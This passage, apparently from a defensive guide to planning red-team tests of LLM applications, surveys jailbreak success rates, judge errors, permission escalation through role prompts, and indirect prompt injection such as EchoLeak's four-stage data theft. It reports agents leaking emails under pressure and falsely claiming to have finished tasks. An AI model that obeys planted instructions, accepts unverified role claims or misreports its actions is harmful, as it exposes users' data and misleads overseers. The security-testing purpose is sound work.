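0.852 × 0.02 + 0.096 × 0.98 ≈ 0.111.

The team would report a success rate of 11%, and only about 15% of the flagged replies would be real successes. It can correct the rate by solving the formula for the true value:

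*α* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

A measured rate of 15% then becomes about 7%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones, so the labelled examples should come from the application under test.

False flags inflate an attack's measured success rate most when one flag in many tries counts as a success. If its errors are independent, this judge has a better than 60% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a comparison in which an attack that draws many samples had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest after it.

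Some of the models used to judge whether a jailbreak worked miss many of the successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests several judges on 596 replies labeled by humans. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the successes, but about one in six of the replies it flagged were not successes. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply reversed the chat models' verdicts between 39% and 88% of the time.

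Franco examined a sample of successful attacks that all of his judges had confirmed. About a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A person who skims the first lines would make the same mistake as the chat models.

Changing the judge can reverse which model looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) finds, in experiments limited to small models, that the choice of judge can affect the reported rate more than the choice of attack.

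Franco addressed this with a panel of five models from five companies and counted a success only if four agreed. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that a first judge had flagged, depending on the attack and the target. It reviewed only those flagged replies, so it could not catch successes that the first judge had missed.

A small team can check for both kinds of error by hand, by reading every flagged reply in full and then a random sample of the rest. If a random sample of 299 passed replies contains no successful attacks, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all passed replies are missed successes. The check should start early, because an automated attack also uses the judge's verdicts to choose what to try next.

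### Results from 2024 to 2026

Jailbreaks worked on all 17 popular consumer AI applications tested by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports the results as of 10 November 2024. The testers typed their prompts into the products' own web pages and checked the answers by hand. For each of eight goals, they used six single-message techniques and two multi-message techniques. They wrote five prompts per technique and ran each five times, for a total of 25 attempts per combination of application, goal and technique.

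When the goal was dangerous content, such as malware or hate speech, the one-message techniques succeeded in 20.7% to 28.3% of attempts and the longer conversations in 39.5% to 54.6%. Unit 42 concluded that conversations generally work better for such goals. However, it compared the average for the two conversational techniques it considered most effective with the average for a mixed group of six one-message techniques. One of those six, storytelling, succeeded in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts, more than either conversational technique. The once famous "do anything now" persona succeeded in less than 10%. Attempts to extract training data or personal information almost always failed.

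The leading developers' models are much harder to jailbreak now than in 2024, according to the head of Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In its first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some open-source models within minutes, and usually broke models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Its October 2026 contest, with $300,000 in prizes, was about instructions hidden in material that agents read.

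The results for Fable 5.1 depend heavily on the subject and on what counts as an attempt.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, cyberattacks | Over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs, cyberattacks | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, harmful and dual-use questions | 200 questions | Useful information for 2 |
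| Franco, one persuasive message | 7,826 harmful requests, one try each | 7.63% succeeded |
| Franco, automated tree search | 7,826 harmful requests, one search each | 8.75% succeeded |

The first three tests come from Anthropic's system card and covered the product's safeguards, while Franco tested the model without an application's system prompt, output filters or monitoring. His results also varied by subject. For the two attacks combined, 1.17% of attempts on cybersecurity succeeded, against 27.4% for insults and harassment and 45.6% for psychological manipulation. A company with a customer chatbot may care more about harassment and manipulation than about exploits.

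Franco counts each tree search as one attempt, even though a single search can send many prompts. The persuasive message therefore needs far fewer prompts per success against this model, which matters to a team limited to 3,000 prompts.

OpenAI reports similar progress. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test with conversational attackers, in which a model passes at *n* attempts only if it withstands all of them. Astra again did better than its predecessors.

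Old disguises and stock personas now rarely work against some models. In Franco's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, fixed encodings, role-play templates and similar devices succeeded in less than 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. New disguises can still work. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes one that hides instructions until the system decrypts them in an environment it treats as trusted. Conversational attacks also remain effective. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information on biological weapons from major chatbots in five turns or fewer.

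Products also differ so much that progress at the leading laboratories is weak evidence about an application built on another company's model. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covers tests from November and December 2025 in which researchers posed as users planning attacks. Without needing jailbreak prompts, they got practical help in every response from Perplexity and 97% of responses from Meta AI, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%.

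### Whether the developer's tests carry over

A company that rents a well-known model might reasonably leave jailbreak testing to the model's developer. Two of the outside firms in the table together sent more than 13,000 prompts, over four times the budget of 3,000. If the company finds a weakness in the model itself, it usually cannot retrain the model, so it can only report the problem or add its own defences.

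But the company's customers use a different system from the one the developer tested, and a system prompt alone can change how the model responds. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with the one from its claude.ai website, which includes safety instructions. The share of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects rose from zero to 0.34%.

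The ranking of models also changed. Fable 5.1 did worst of the five Claude models tested without a system prompt, but came second of the four tested on claude.ai, almost level with the best. A company that connects to the model directly doesn't get the website's prompt and has to write its own. These figures are for plain harmful requests under deliberately strict grading, so they show that a system prompt changes behaviour, but they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

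Filters are another difference. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without the classifiers it uses in production, so the results cover only one layer of protection. An application could do better than those results, depending on how good its filters are. Unit 42 had expected the 17 products to have robust protections beyond those of their models, yet it jailbroke them all.

Results from one model version may not hold for the next. Franco ran two attacks, tree search and persuasion, against both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Together they succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. He used a newer attacker model in the later round, so he trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Fable 5 also replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply cannot be harmful. When Franco counted only attempts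 that got a reply, the success rates for tree search were fairly similar, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, but those for persuasion were still far apart, at 0.69% and 9.50%.

The evidence on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, is weaker. MITRE lists fine-tuning as a way for attackers to reduce refusals on purpose. This shows that further training can weaken refusals, but not that a few thousand polite customer-service conversations will. The tests are worth repeating after fine-tuning, though this evidence is only a weak reason to expect a failure.

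Applications that accept new types of input need jailbreak tests beyond those the model's developer can run. OpenAI tests Astra on harmful requests that combine text and images, but it cannot test every customer's document scanner or speech transcriber. If the application accepts images, the team can start by putting a harmful request in a picture, a kind of jailbreak that worked for Microsoft.

The developer's results should carry over best to an application that uses the current model unchanged, keeps the developer's filters and accepts only text. In other cases, the team can measure the difference by sending the same 500 harmful requests to the bare model and to the application. At Anthropic's two rates, the team would see about 27 failures in one setup and two in the other. This would use 1,000 of the 3,000 attempts, but a smaller test would be enough if the team only wants to know whether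 its changes have made the model dramatically worse.

### When a jailbreak reveals nothing new

If someone jailbreaks a shop's assistant into explaining how to pick a lock, the shop could decide that the test was a waste of time, because a search engine would have turned up the same explanation. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks follows similar reasoning. It first scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and a score of zero ends the assessment. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. It would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

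In GAO's tests, jailbroken chatbots assembled existing information into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. An assistant should therefore be compared with the best tool an attacker can already use, including those chatbots, rather than with a search engine. A shop's assistant built on a similar model still adds nothing to what the attacker can do. The objection holds for a text-only assistant that uses a publicly available model, has no private data or powerful tools, and serves ordinary adult customers. Its owner might still fear an embarrassing screenshot, but a few dozen attempts to elicit insults and slurs would address most of that worry.

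Jailbreaks matter more when a company has special access to a stronger or less restricted model. For example, Anthropic offers vetted customers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in some fields. If one of those customers built Mythos 5.1 into a tool for its own clients, a client could use a jailbreak to get help that they could not get elsewhere.

The argument that users could find the same material with a search engine also fails when the reply itself does the harm, as when a homework helper writes sexual messages to a child or a wellbeing chatbot encourages self-harm. For such products, and for general chatbots open to the public, it is sensible to test jailbreaks first.

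Testers need to look more closely at the tools when the system is an agent. A jailbroken recruiting assistant that can send email might send applicants abusive messages, which a search engine would not do. It can give a recruiter access to the salary file only if no software checks her login. In that case she may not need a jailbreak, because telling the assistant that she is an administrator might be enough.

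## The case for testing permission escalation through role prompts first

If a recruiter gets the salary file by telling the assistant that she is an administrator, the company has lost data. Testers can see this in the log of tool calls, so they don't have to argue about whether a reply was harmful enough to count. The attack takes one sentence and no technical skill. Whether it can work depends mostly on how the developer connected the assistant to the company's records, and a tester can often find that out in minutes.

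### Three kinds of role prompt and two results

The role prompts that Damianakis and Psounis distinguish include false claims of status, personas, and fake system messages. In a false claim of status, the user tells the model something about herself, for example that the head of IT has approved her request. Personas describe the model instead, and they mostly serve as jailbreaks without giving the user any new rank. With a fake system message, the user hopes that the model will rank her text above ordinary user messages.

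Any of these can make a model more deferential. It might greet the user as a colleague, go into more technical detail or drop its usual warnings. Permission escalation occurs only if the user gets the model to reveal data or take an action that her account does not entitle her to.

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) shows that a model can say it is unable to verify a user's role and later accept that role anyway. The researchers told five models that the user had helped develop them, and all five replied that they could not verify this. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and answered with a mixture of public documentation and engineering detail. Claude refused to write the test. ChatGPT wrote one but maintained that good answers would prove knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral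 Medium 3.5 marked the answers and declared the user verified, although they had no records to check the answers against. Llama 3.2 also accepted the user and claimed it could see its own runtime settings, but some of what it described did not match the computer it was running on.

As far as the researchers could tell, none of this gave the user any new access. Qwen and Mistral replied that the verified status changed nothing about their tools or restrictions, and Llama still refused to reveal server names and passwords. But this evidence is limited, because Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether access had changed instead of trying a restricted tool, and they report only one outcome for each model. They also warn of a risk they did not observe. An application might save a conversation summary that lists the user as a verified developer, and a later session might treat that note as fact.

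*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any agent action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires. By that definition, an assistant escalates when it opens an unnecessary file, even if the user could have opened the file herself. The narrower meaning is easier to test because a team can look up what each account may do, whereas the broader one would require it to work out the minimum set of actions for each task.

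### How a sentence can stand in for a login

Suppose the recruiting assistant can look up salaries, and the company allows only HR managers to see them. In a safe design, the application attaches the recruiter's credentials to every tool call. Even if the model accepts her false claim to be an administrator and requests a colleague's salary, the salary database checks only her credentials and rejects the request.

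In a riskier design, the developer gives the assistant its own account, which can read everything because the assistant serves both recruiters and HR managers. A line in the system prompt tells the model to give salaries only to HR managers. When the recruiter makes the same claim, the model writes the same request, but the database now checks the assistant's account, which has the right to read salaries, and returns the salary. All the software works as designed, but the only check on the recruiter is whether the model accepts her claim.

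Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

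Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used its own licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but couldn't tell the operating system which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user who has no right to write to the billing file has no such capability to give.

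The recruiting assistant with its own account has the same two sources of authority, and it is easier to mislead than a compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit what an LLM does when it is confused. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the assistant would have only a recruiter's rights while answering a recruiter.

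OWASP's Top 10 lists the underlying design fault as "excessive agency", which ranks higher in the 2026 edition than before. An application has excessive agency when it gives a model more tools, wider permissions or more freedom to act without approval than its job requires. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) connects this fault to permission escalation because, if a model decides how to use wide permissions, an attacker can get past a security boundary by influencing that decision with words. The proposed remedy is to tie access to defined roles and grant as little as possible, so that a misled model can do only limited damage.

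A tester should therefore start by finding out whose account each tool uses. OWASP's direct test, a crafted tool call that bypasses the model, can confirm this. If the salary database rejects a call that carries the recruiter's credentials, no wording in the chat will make it accept the same call. The team can then drop that tool from its role-prompt tests and move on to others. If the tool runs on the assistant's own account, the model is the only barrier, and the team should test role prompts against it right away.

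### Cases in which agents lent out their rights

AppOmni, a security company, found one agent using another's abilities in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a platform whose agents handle office work such as IT tickets. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello set up an administrator and a second user who could create tickets but not read other people's. As the second user, he filed a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it could not do so alone. The administrator then triggered an agent that read and categorised tickets. That agent used another that could edit records, and the restricted text appeared in the second user's ticket.

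The agents ran with the rights of whoever had started the session, in this case the administrator. The product's protection against prompt injection was switched on. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that this behaviour was the expected result of default settings, not a bug. ServiceNow confirmed to him that it was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a tool for monitoring such agents, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the finding hard to dismiss.

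Nobody in that case claimed a role. The attack text was in a ticket, so the delivery method was indirect prompt injection and only the result was permission escalation. The same is true of an experiment by Ji and colleagues with a smart-home agent that served an owner and guests. They combined the owner's request to read guests' messages with a guest's order to open the front door. The order often worked even against a model trained specifically to resist injections, though they give no success rate.

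*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes attacks in which people without authority talked directly to AI agents. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts, chat and control of their own servers. One researcher, who did not own the agent he was talking to, complained about a lost email, blamed the agent for a breach of privacy and said time was running out. The agent sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the text of nine unrelated ones. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but passed on the whole email, including the number.

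A false claim of identity apparently worked too. *AI Infrastructure Safety*, an outside summary of the study, describes an agent that accepted a changed display name as proof that the speaker was its owner. The setup was unusually permissive because the researchers let several people share an agent, which the makers of the agent software advise against. The study shows what can happen when the model is the only safeguard, but not how often companies build systems that way.

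In the best documented of these cases, the attacker got data by making an ordinary request under time pressure. A team that tests only claims of high status could miss this kind of attack, so it should also test having a low-privilege user ask for data.

### How models learn the instruction hierarchy

When the model itself has to block the escalation, the outcome depends partly on how well it follows the instruction hierarchy. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues did early work in 2024 that trained models to follow lower-ranking requests that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflicted. Later training sets added detailed grading, automatically checked answers and attacks that adapt to the model.

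OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. Let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply remains, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the developer forbids the model to reveal any salary and a user asks for one, the two instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the user's request. Claiming to be an administrator doesn't give the user any more authority.

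But the rule does not settle the case of the recruiting assistant. Its developer wrote that HR managers may see salaries, so a recruiter who falsely claims to be one appears to meet that condition and contradicts nothing the developer wrote. A model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still give her the file. To prevent this, the application has to tell the model who has logged in, through a channel that users cannot write to, or better still, make the access decision in software.

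Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones, even under attack. Another model wrote simple tasks, each with a high-ranking instruction, a gap for a lower-ranking message and a short program to check the reply. An attacker model then filled the gap, tried its text on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini answered the final text several times, and the training made replies that passed the check more likely. Some tasks counted a refusal as a failure. Without these tasks, the model learned to refuse harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones.

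To test the training, they paid 127 people to attack the model and offered bounties for success. The training reduced successful attacks from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%, even though the attackers made more attempts per task against the trained model, 52 on average instead of 33. Adding a second model to check the replies lowered the figure to 7.1%. The success rate per attempt against the trained model was 0.4%. The training also made the model more resistant to fake system messages that handed authority to the attacker. An automated attacker that learned from its results against the trained model still became steadily more successful.

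### How well the hierarchy holds

GPT-5-Mini is a small model, and other models vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions, checking both replies and tool calls. On average, the models obeyed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user over instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time. These averages depended heavily on the type of rule, and the rules about tools matter most for permission escalation.

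| Rule in the system prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Call no tools at all | 53.2% |
| Call no tools except those allowed | 70.4% |
| Do not call one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Do not use a tool with forbidden arguments or targets | 91.5% |

The low figure for the first rule is less of a concern because a developer who wants no tool calls can leave the tools out. The last rule is closer to the salary problem, where the assistant may use the lookup tool but not for every record. On average, models broke this rule about once in twelve tries, which is too often for a rule that protects private data. GPT 5.4 never broke any of the four rules. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the last rule 95.7% of the time but averaged 81.6% on the other three.

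On 99 shared scenarios, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A developer can make that change in minutes, so the team should test the improved prompt too. The users in these scenarios asked for forbidden things, directly or indirectly, in a single message and without claiming any special status. The figures therefore measure compliance under ordinary requests, and a user who persisted and convincingly claimed special status might succeed more often.

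Small models that companies run themselves can be much weaker. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B handled only 4.39% of conflicting tool-use tasks correctly when it answered without reasoning first. Reasoning raised this to 26.60%, and extra training with a reminder of the hierarchy raised it to 38.66%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares eight models and finds that some favour the system prompt, some favour the user, and some are unaffected by the source of an instruction. The comparison used only rules about format, wording and style, so its results might not predict how a model treats a rule about private data.

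### Judging the source of text by its style

One explanation for these failures is that models often misjudge where text came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this inside the models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in the labels for system, user, tool result, and the model's reply and private reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the label around each token. Because the text was always the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

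They applied the probes to real conversations in which the style of the text didn't match its label. When they put messages written by users under the tool label, the probes gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text was a user message, across four models. The probability that it was a tool result never exceeded 20%. In one small model, gpt-oss-20b, text that sounded like the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning even inside a user message. The models seem to encode how text sounds and how it is labelled in the same way, and when the two conflict, the sound usually has more influence.

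The researchers also exploited this weakness with an attack that adds invented text in the style of the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded in about 60% of attempts on average against six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all standard jailbreaks. When another model rewrote the invented reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

In a further experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to send a file of passwords to an outsider. The researchers framed this same order in 212 ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, they compared how often the attack succeeded with how strongly the probe classified the order as user text. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The relationship persisted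 among framings that declared the same role, so the declaration does not fully explain it.

The rise from 2% to 70% comes from gpt-oss-20b alone, which was an easy target. In an earlier test it obeyed 26% of standard injections, while the other models obeyed 0% to 2%. The probes need access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use them only on open models. They chose four, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The newest model they attacked was GPT-5, which is older than GPT-6 Astra and the Fable models. Later models have done well on fixed tests. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction McCauley and colleagues hid in tool results, and GPT 5.4 resisted 97.2%.

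Ye and colleagues would not find those scores reassuring, because they think models pass such tests by recognising familiar attacks and remain open to new ones. Nobody can check this directly for closed models without their makers' help. The study also made tool results pass as user messages, which differs from making a recruiter pass as an administrator. It even gives a reason to doubt that fake system messages work, because the probes classified text near the start of the input as system text, and adding system labels later in the input made no difference. Since style may matter more than content, it makes sense to test the same claim in several styles, such as a casual remark, an IT notice and a line from a configuration file.

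### Comparing accounts with different rights

In a sound test, the team sends the same request from an account with permission and one without it, both with and without the claimed role. For the recruiting assistant, the team creates a test HR manager and a test recruiter, and adds a fictional employee with an unusual salary, say £61,347. Both accounts ask for that salary, first plainly and then while claiming to be an administrator. Each attempt needs a new session so that a claim made in one can't affect the next through the assistant's memory.

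The result depends on what the log shows. In the table, "returned" means that the tool sent back the planted salary.

| Recruiter, no claim | Recruiter, with claim | HR manager | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not returned | Not returned | Returned | The access rule held in these runs |
| Not returned | Returned | Returned | The claim led to permission escalation |
| Returned | Returned | Returned | The access rule is missing, and the claim makes no difference |
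| Not returned | Not returned | Not returned | The tool or the test is broken, so the refusals prove nothing |

A team that skips the plain request would blame the role prompt for a leak that anyone could have caused by asking. If it doesn't also test with the HR manager, it might mistake a broken lookup tool for a secure one. The HR manager should make the claim too, because an assistant that becomes suspicious and refuses a legitimate user has a different fault.

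The log is better evidence of a leak than the model's reply. Llama 3.2 described settings that it probably could not see, and a tester who believed it would have reported a leak. A tester who relies on the reply could also miss a failure if the tool returns the salary but the model does not repeat it. As with document search, that still counts as a failure. If the model requests the salary and the database blocks the request, the claim has changed the model's behavior without exposing the data. This is worth recording as deference, because a later change to the software could turn it into a leak.

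When the request is for an action, the tester should also check whether the action was carried out. Several agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One said it had deleted a secret email, but its owner found it still in the mailbox. If the recruiter asks the assistant to give her account more rights, the tester should then check the account's actual permissions.

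One run in each cell isn't enough. If a claim works 5% of the time, a team needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The recruiter needs that many runs both with and without the claim. Ten runs for each version of the HR manager's request are enough to show that the tool works, which brings the total to 138 for one record and one wording of the claim. If the recruiter gets the salary in 3 of 59 plain requests and 20 of 59 with the claim, the application leaks the salary even without the claim, and the claim makes the leak much more likely, so the team should report both figures.

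In a second version of the test, the recruiter makes her claim in one session and asks for the salary in the next. This checks for the danger that Abbas and Xu describe, in which an unproven claim is saved in a note and later treated as fact.

### Why ordinary access-control testing can miss it

Someone who tests conventional software might object that this is ordinary access control. The lasting fix is in the software around the model, and a direct tool call can expose the worst design faults without a clever prompt. Ji and colleagues built a system that labels agents, tools and databases and blocks forbidden combinations by fixed rules, and it stopped every attack in their tests. On this view, a company should hire an access-control specialist and leave its LLM red team to test other things.

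Much of this is right, and the direct tool calls should come first whoever makes them. But the checks are often missing. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) finds that the frameworks developers use to build agents lack basic components for authorisation. Developers have to build these themselves, and adding a sentence to the system prompt is quicker.

Conventional tests can also pass when the application is unsafe. In the ServiceNow case, a tester who logged in as the second user and tried to open the restricted ticket would have been refused, because that access rule worked. The leak appeared only after an administrator's agent read text that the second user had written. To find such a leak, testers have to run the agents on realistic text from users with different access rights.

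Software can close that path too. *Conflux* (2026) proposes allowing an action only if everyone whose text the agent has taken into account is authorised for it, and checking this without consulting the model. The rule would have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the second user had no right to the restricted ticket. The evidence for it comes from simplified models of the defence and from agents that only read data. Taken literally, it could also stop an HR manager from looking up a salary while an applicant's CV is in the conversation, if the applicant counts as the CV's author. Developers might loosen such a rule to keep the assistant useful, and each exception would need testing.

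Some rules are also hard to write as permissions. A company might let its assistant give out an employee's home number only in a family emergency. A login can't show whether there is an emergency, so the model has to judge whether the caller's story is true, and testers have to tell it false stories to check its judgement.

These tests should come first when users have different rights and the assistant's tools run on a shared account, or when an access rule exists only in the prompt. They can wait if all users may see the same data, or if direct calls to the tools show that each one checks the user's own credentials. Even then, an outsider might get text in front of a user who has the rights, as happened with the ServiceNow ticket, and could then act through that user's credentials.

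## The case for testing instructions hidden in documents first

An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV doesn't need an account in the recruiting assistant. An HR manager opens the CV as part of her job, and the assistant reads the instruction while working with her credentials. If the instruction is to look up a salary, the database checks her login and returns the record, because she is allowed to see it. The check that stops a recruiter from posing as an administrator therefore doesn't block this attack.

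When an attack is hidden in a document, the person whose account it uses has done nothing suspicious. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, written by the organisers of a 2026 attack competition, gives this as the difference from ordinary jailbreaking. A company can suspend a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. But if a job applicant hides an instruction in an application, the company's logs will show the HR manager's account, and the applicant can try again under another name.

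An instruction on a public web page can also reach many people, because it can affect every agent that reads the page, whereas a jailbreak usually affects only the conversation in which someone types it. Attackers already publish such instructions. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

### From chatbots to agents

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They showed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot would follow instructions on a web page that the user had asked it to read. The chatbot could do little except talk, so the attacker had to work through the user, for instance by having the chatbot coax personal details out of them. They also warned that an email could make an assistant forward it to other people, spreading like a computer worm.

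Once assistants could act, attackers no longer had to persuade the user of anything. Damianakis and Psounis list vendor-confirmed exploits, including data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a way to run an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot, and account takeover through a browser agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one attack poisoned an agent's memory.

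Model makers have made the attack harder over the same period. SecurityWeek describes Google DeepMind's tests with an automated attacker that writes candidate injections, tries them and refines the strongest. In an email scenario, the attacker's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. But few people in the field expect the rate to reach zero. Since late 2025, both OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said that developers can contain prompt injection but probably can't eliminate it.

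### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it before Aim published the details in June 2025. Microsoft knew of no customers who had been harmed. The attack had four stages, which a tester can check separately.

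| Stage | What happened | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The attacker emailed an employee instructions that read like advice to a colleague and never mentioned an AI | Whether the injection filter flags text written this way |
| Retrieval | The employee asked Copilot a question about work, and its search fetched the email along with internal material | Whether outside mail and private files can end up in the same conversation |
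| Obedience | The model followed the email and copied private details into a web address | Whether the model carries out the order |
| Exit | Copilot's answer contained an image at that address, and the employee's browser requested it automatically | Whether the interface loads images or links from elsewhere |

The request for the image carried the private details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft's filter missed instructions that seemed to address a person, and its software for removing outside links didn't catch links written in one particular way. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker.

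Nothing happened until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to fetch the email. A tester who plants a text and then asks the assistant about something else will see no attack and may wrongly conclude that the application is safe. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for questions that bring planted text into the conversation. It lists the tools and sources an agent can use and writes a realistic request aimed at each. After running the requests, it records which combination of source and tool exposed the agent to hidden instructions, then temporarily blocks that combination so that it can find others in the next round.

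A small team can do a rough version by hand. For the recruiting assistant, the testers could put a different harmless code word in a CV, a vacancy record, a calendar invitation and an attachment, then ask the assistant the questions recruiters ask every day. They can check the logs to see which code words reached the model. The team can then test the sources of those code words first and leave the others for later.

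### Two quick tests of exposure

Before planting any instructions, a team can check whether the application has the three features that make an attack like EchoLeak possible. In 2025, Willison called the combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker's text can tell it to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. According to Damianakis and Psounis, practitioners now assume that no behaviour of the model makes such an agent safe.

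Meta published a similar test later that year, the Agents Rule of Two. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised, so a person might have to approve its actions. The main difference from Willison's test is in the last property, where Willison considers only whether data can get out, while Meta also counts actions such as deleting a file.

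| Application | Willison's conditions | Rule of Two | What an injection could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot before the EchoLeak repair | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Send private data to an outsider |
| An agent that sorts a mailbox but cannot send anything | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Mark an urgent message as read |
| A CV screener that only writes ratings for recruiters | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Get the wrong applicant an interview |

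A score of three on either test is a good reason to put hidden instructions first in the plan. A score of two doesn't mean the application is safe, as the CV screener shows. Neither test covers harm done by the answer itself, so the team has to ask separately who relies on the answers and what harm a false one would do. If the assistant reads nothing that an outsider or a less privileged colleague could have written, the team can test hidden instructions later.

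The scoring is easy to get wrong. Data left Copilot through an image, which few people would list as a communication tool, and a calendar plug-in is just as easy to overlook. Untrusted content includes a colleague's ticket, as in the ServiceNow case, and an agent's saved notes. An agent that reads a malicious web page may save part of it and use it in a later session that seems to contain only trusted material.

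### Direct and indirect attacks in the 2025 competition

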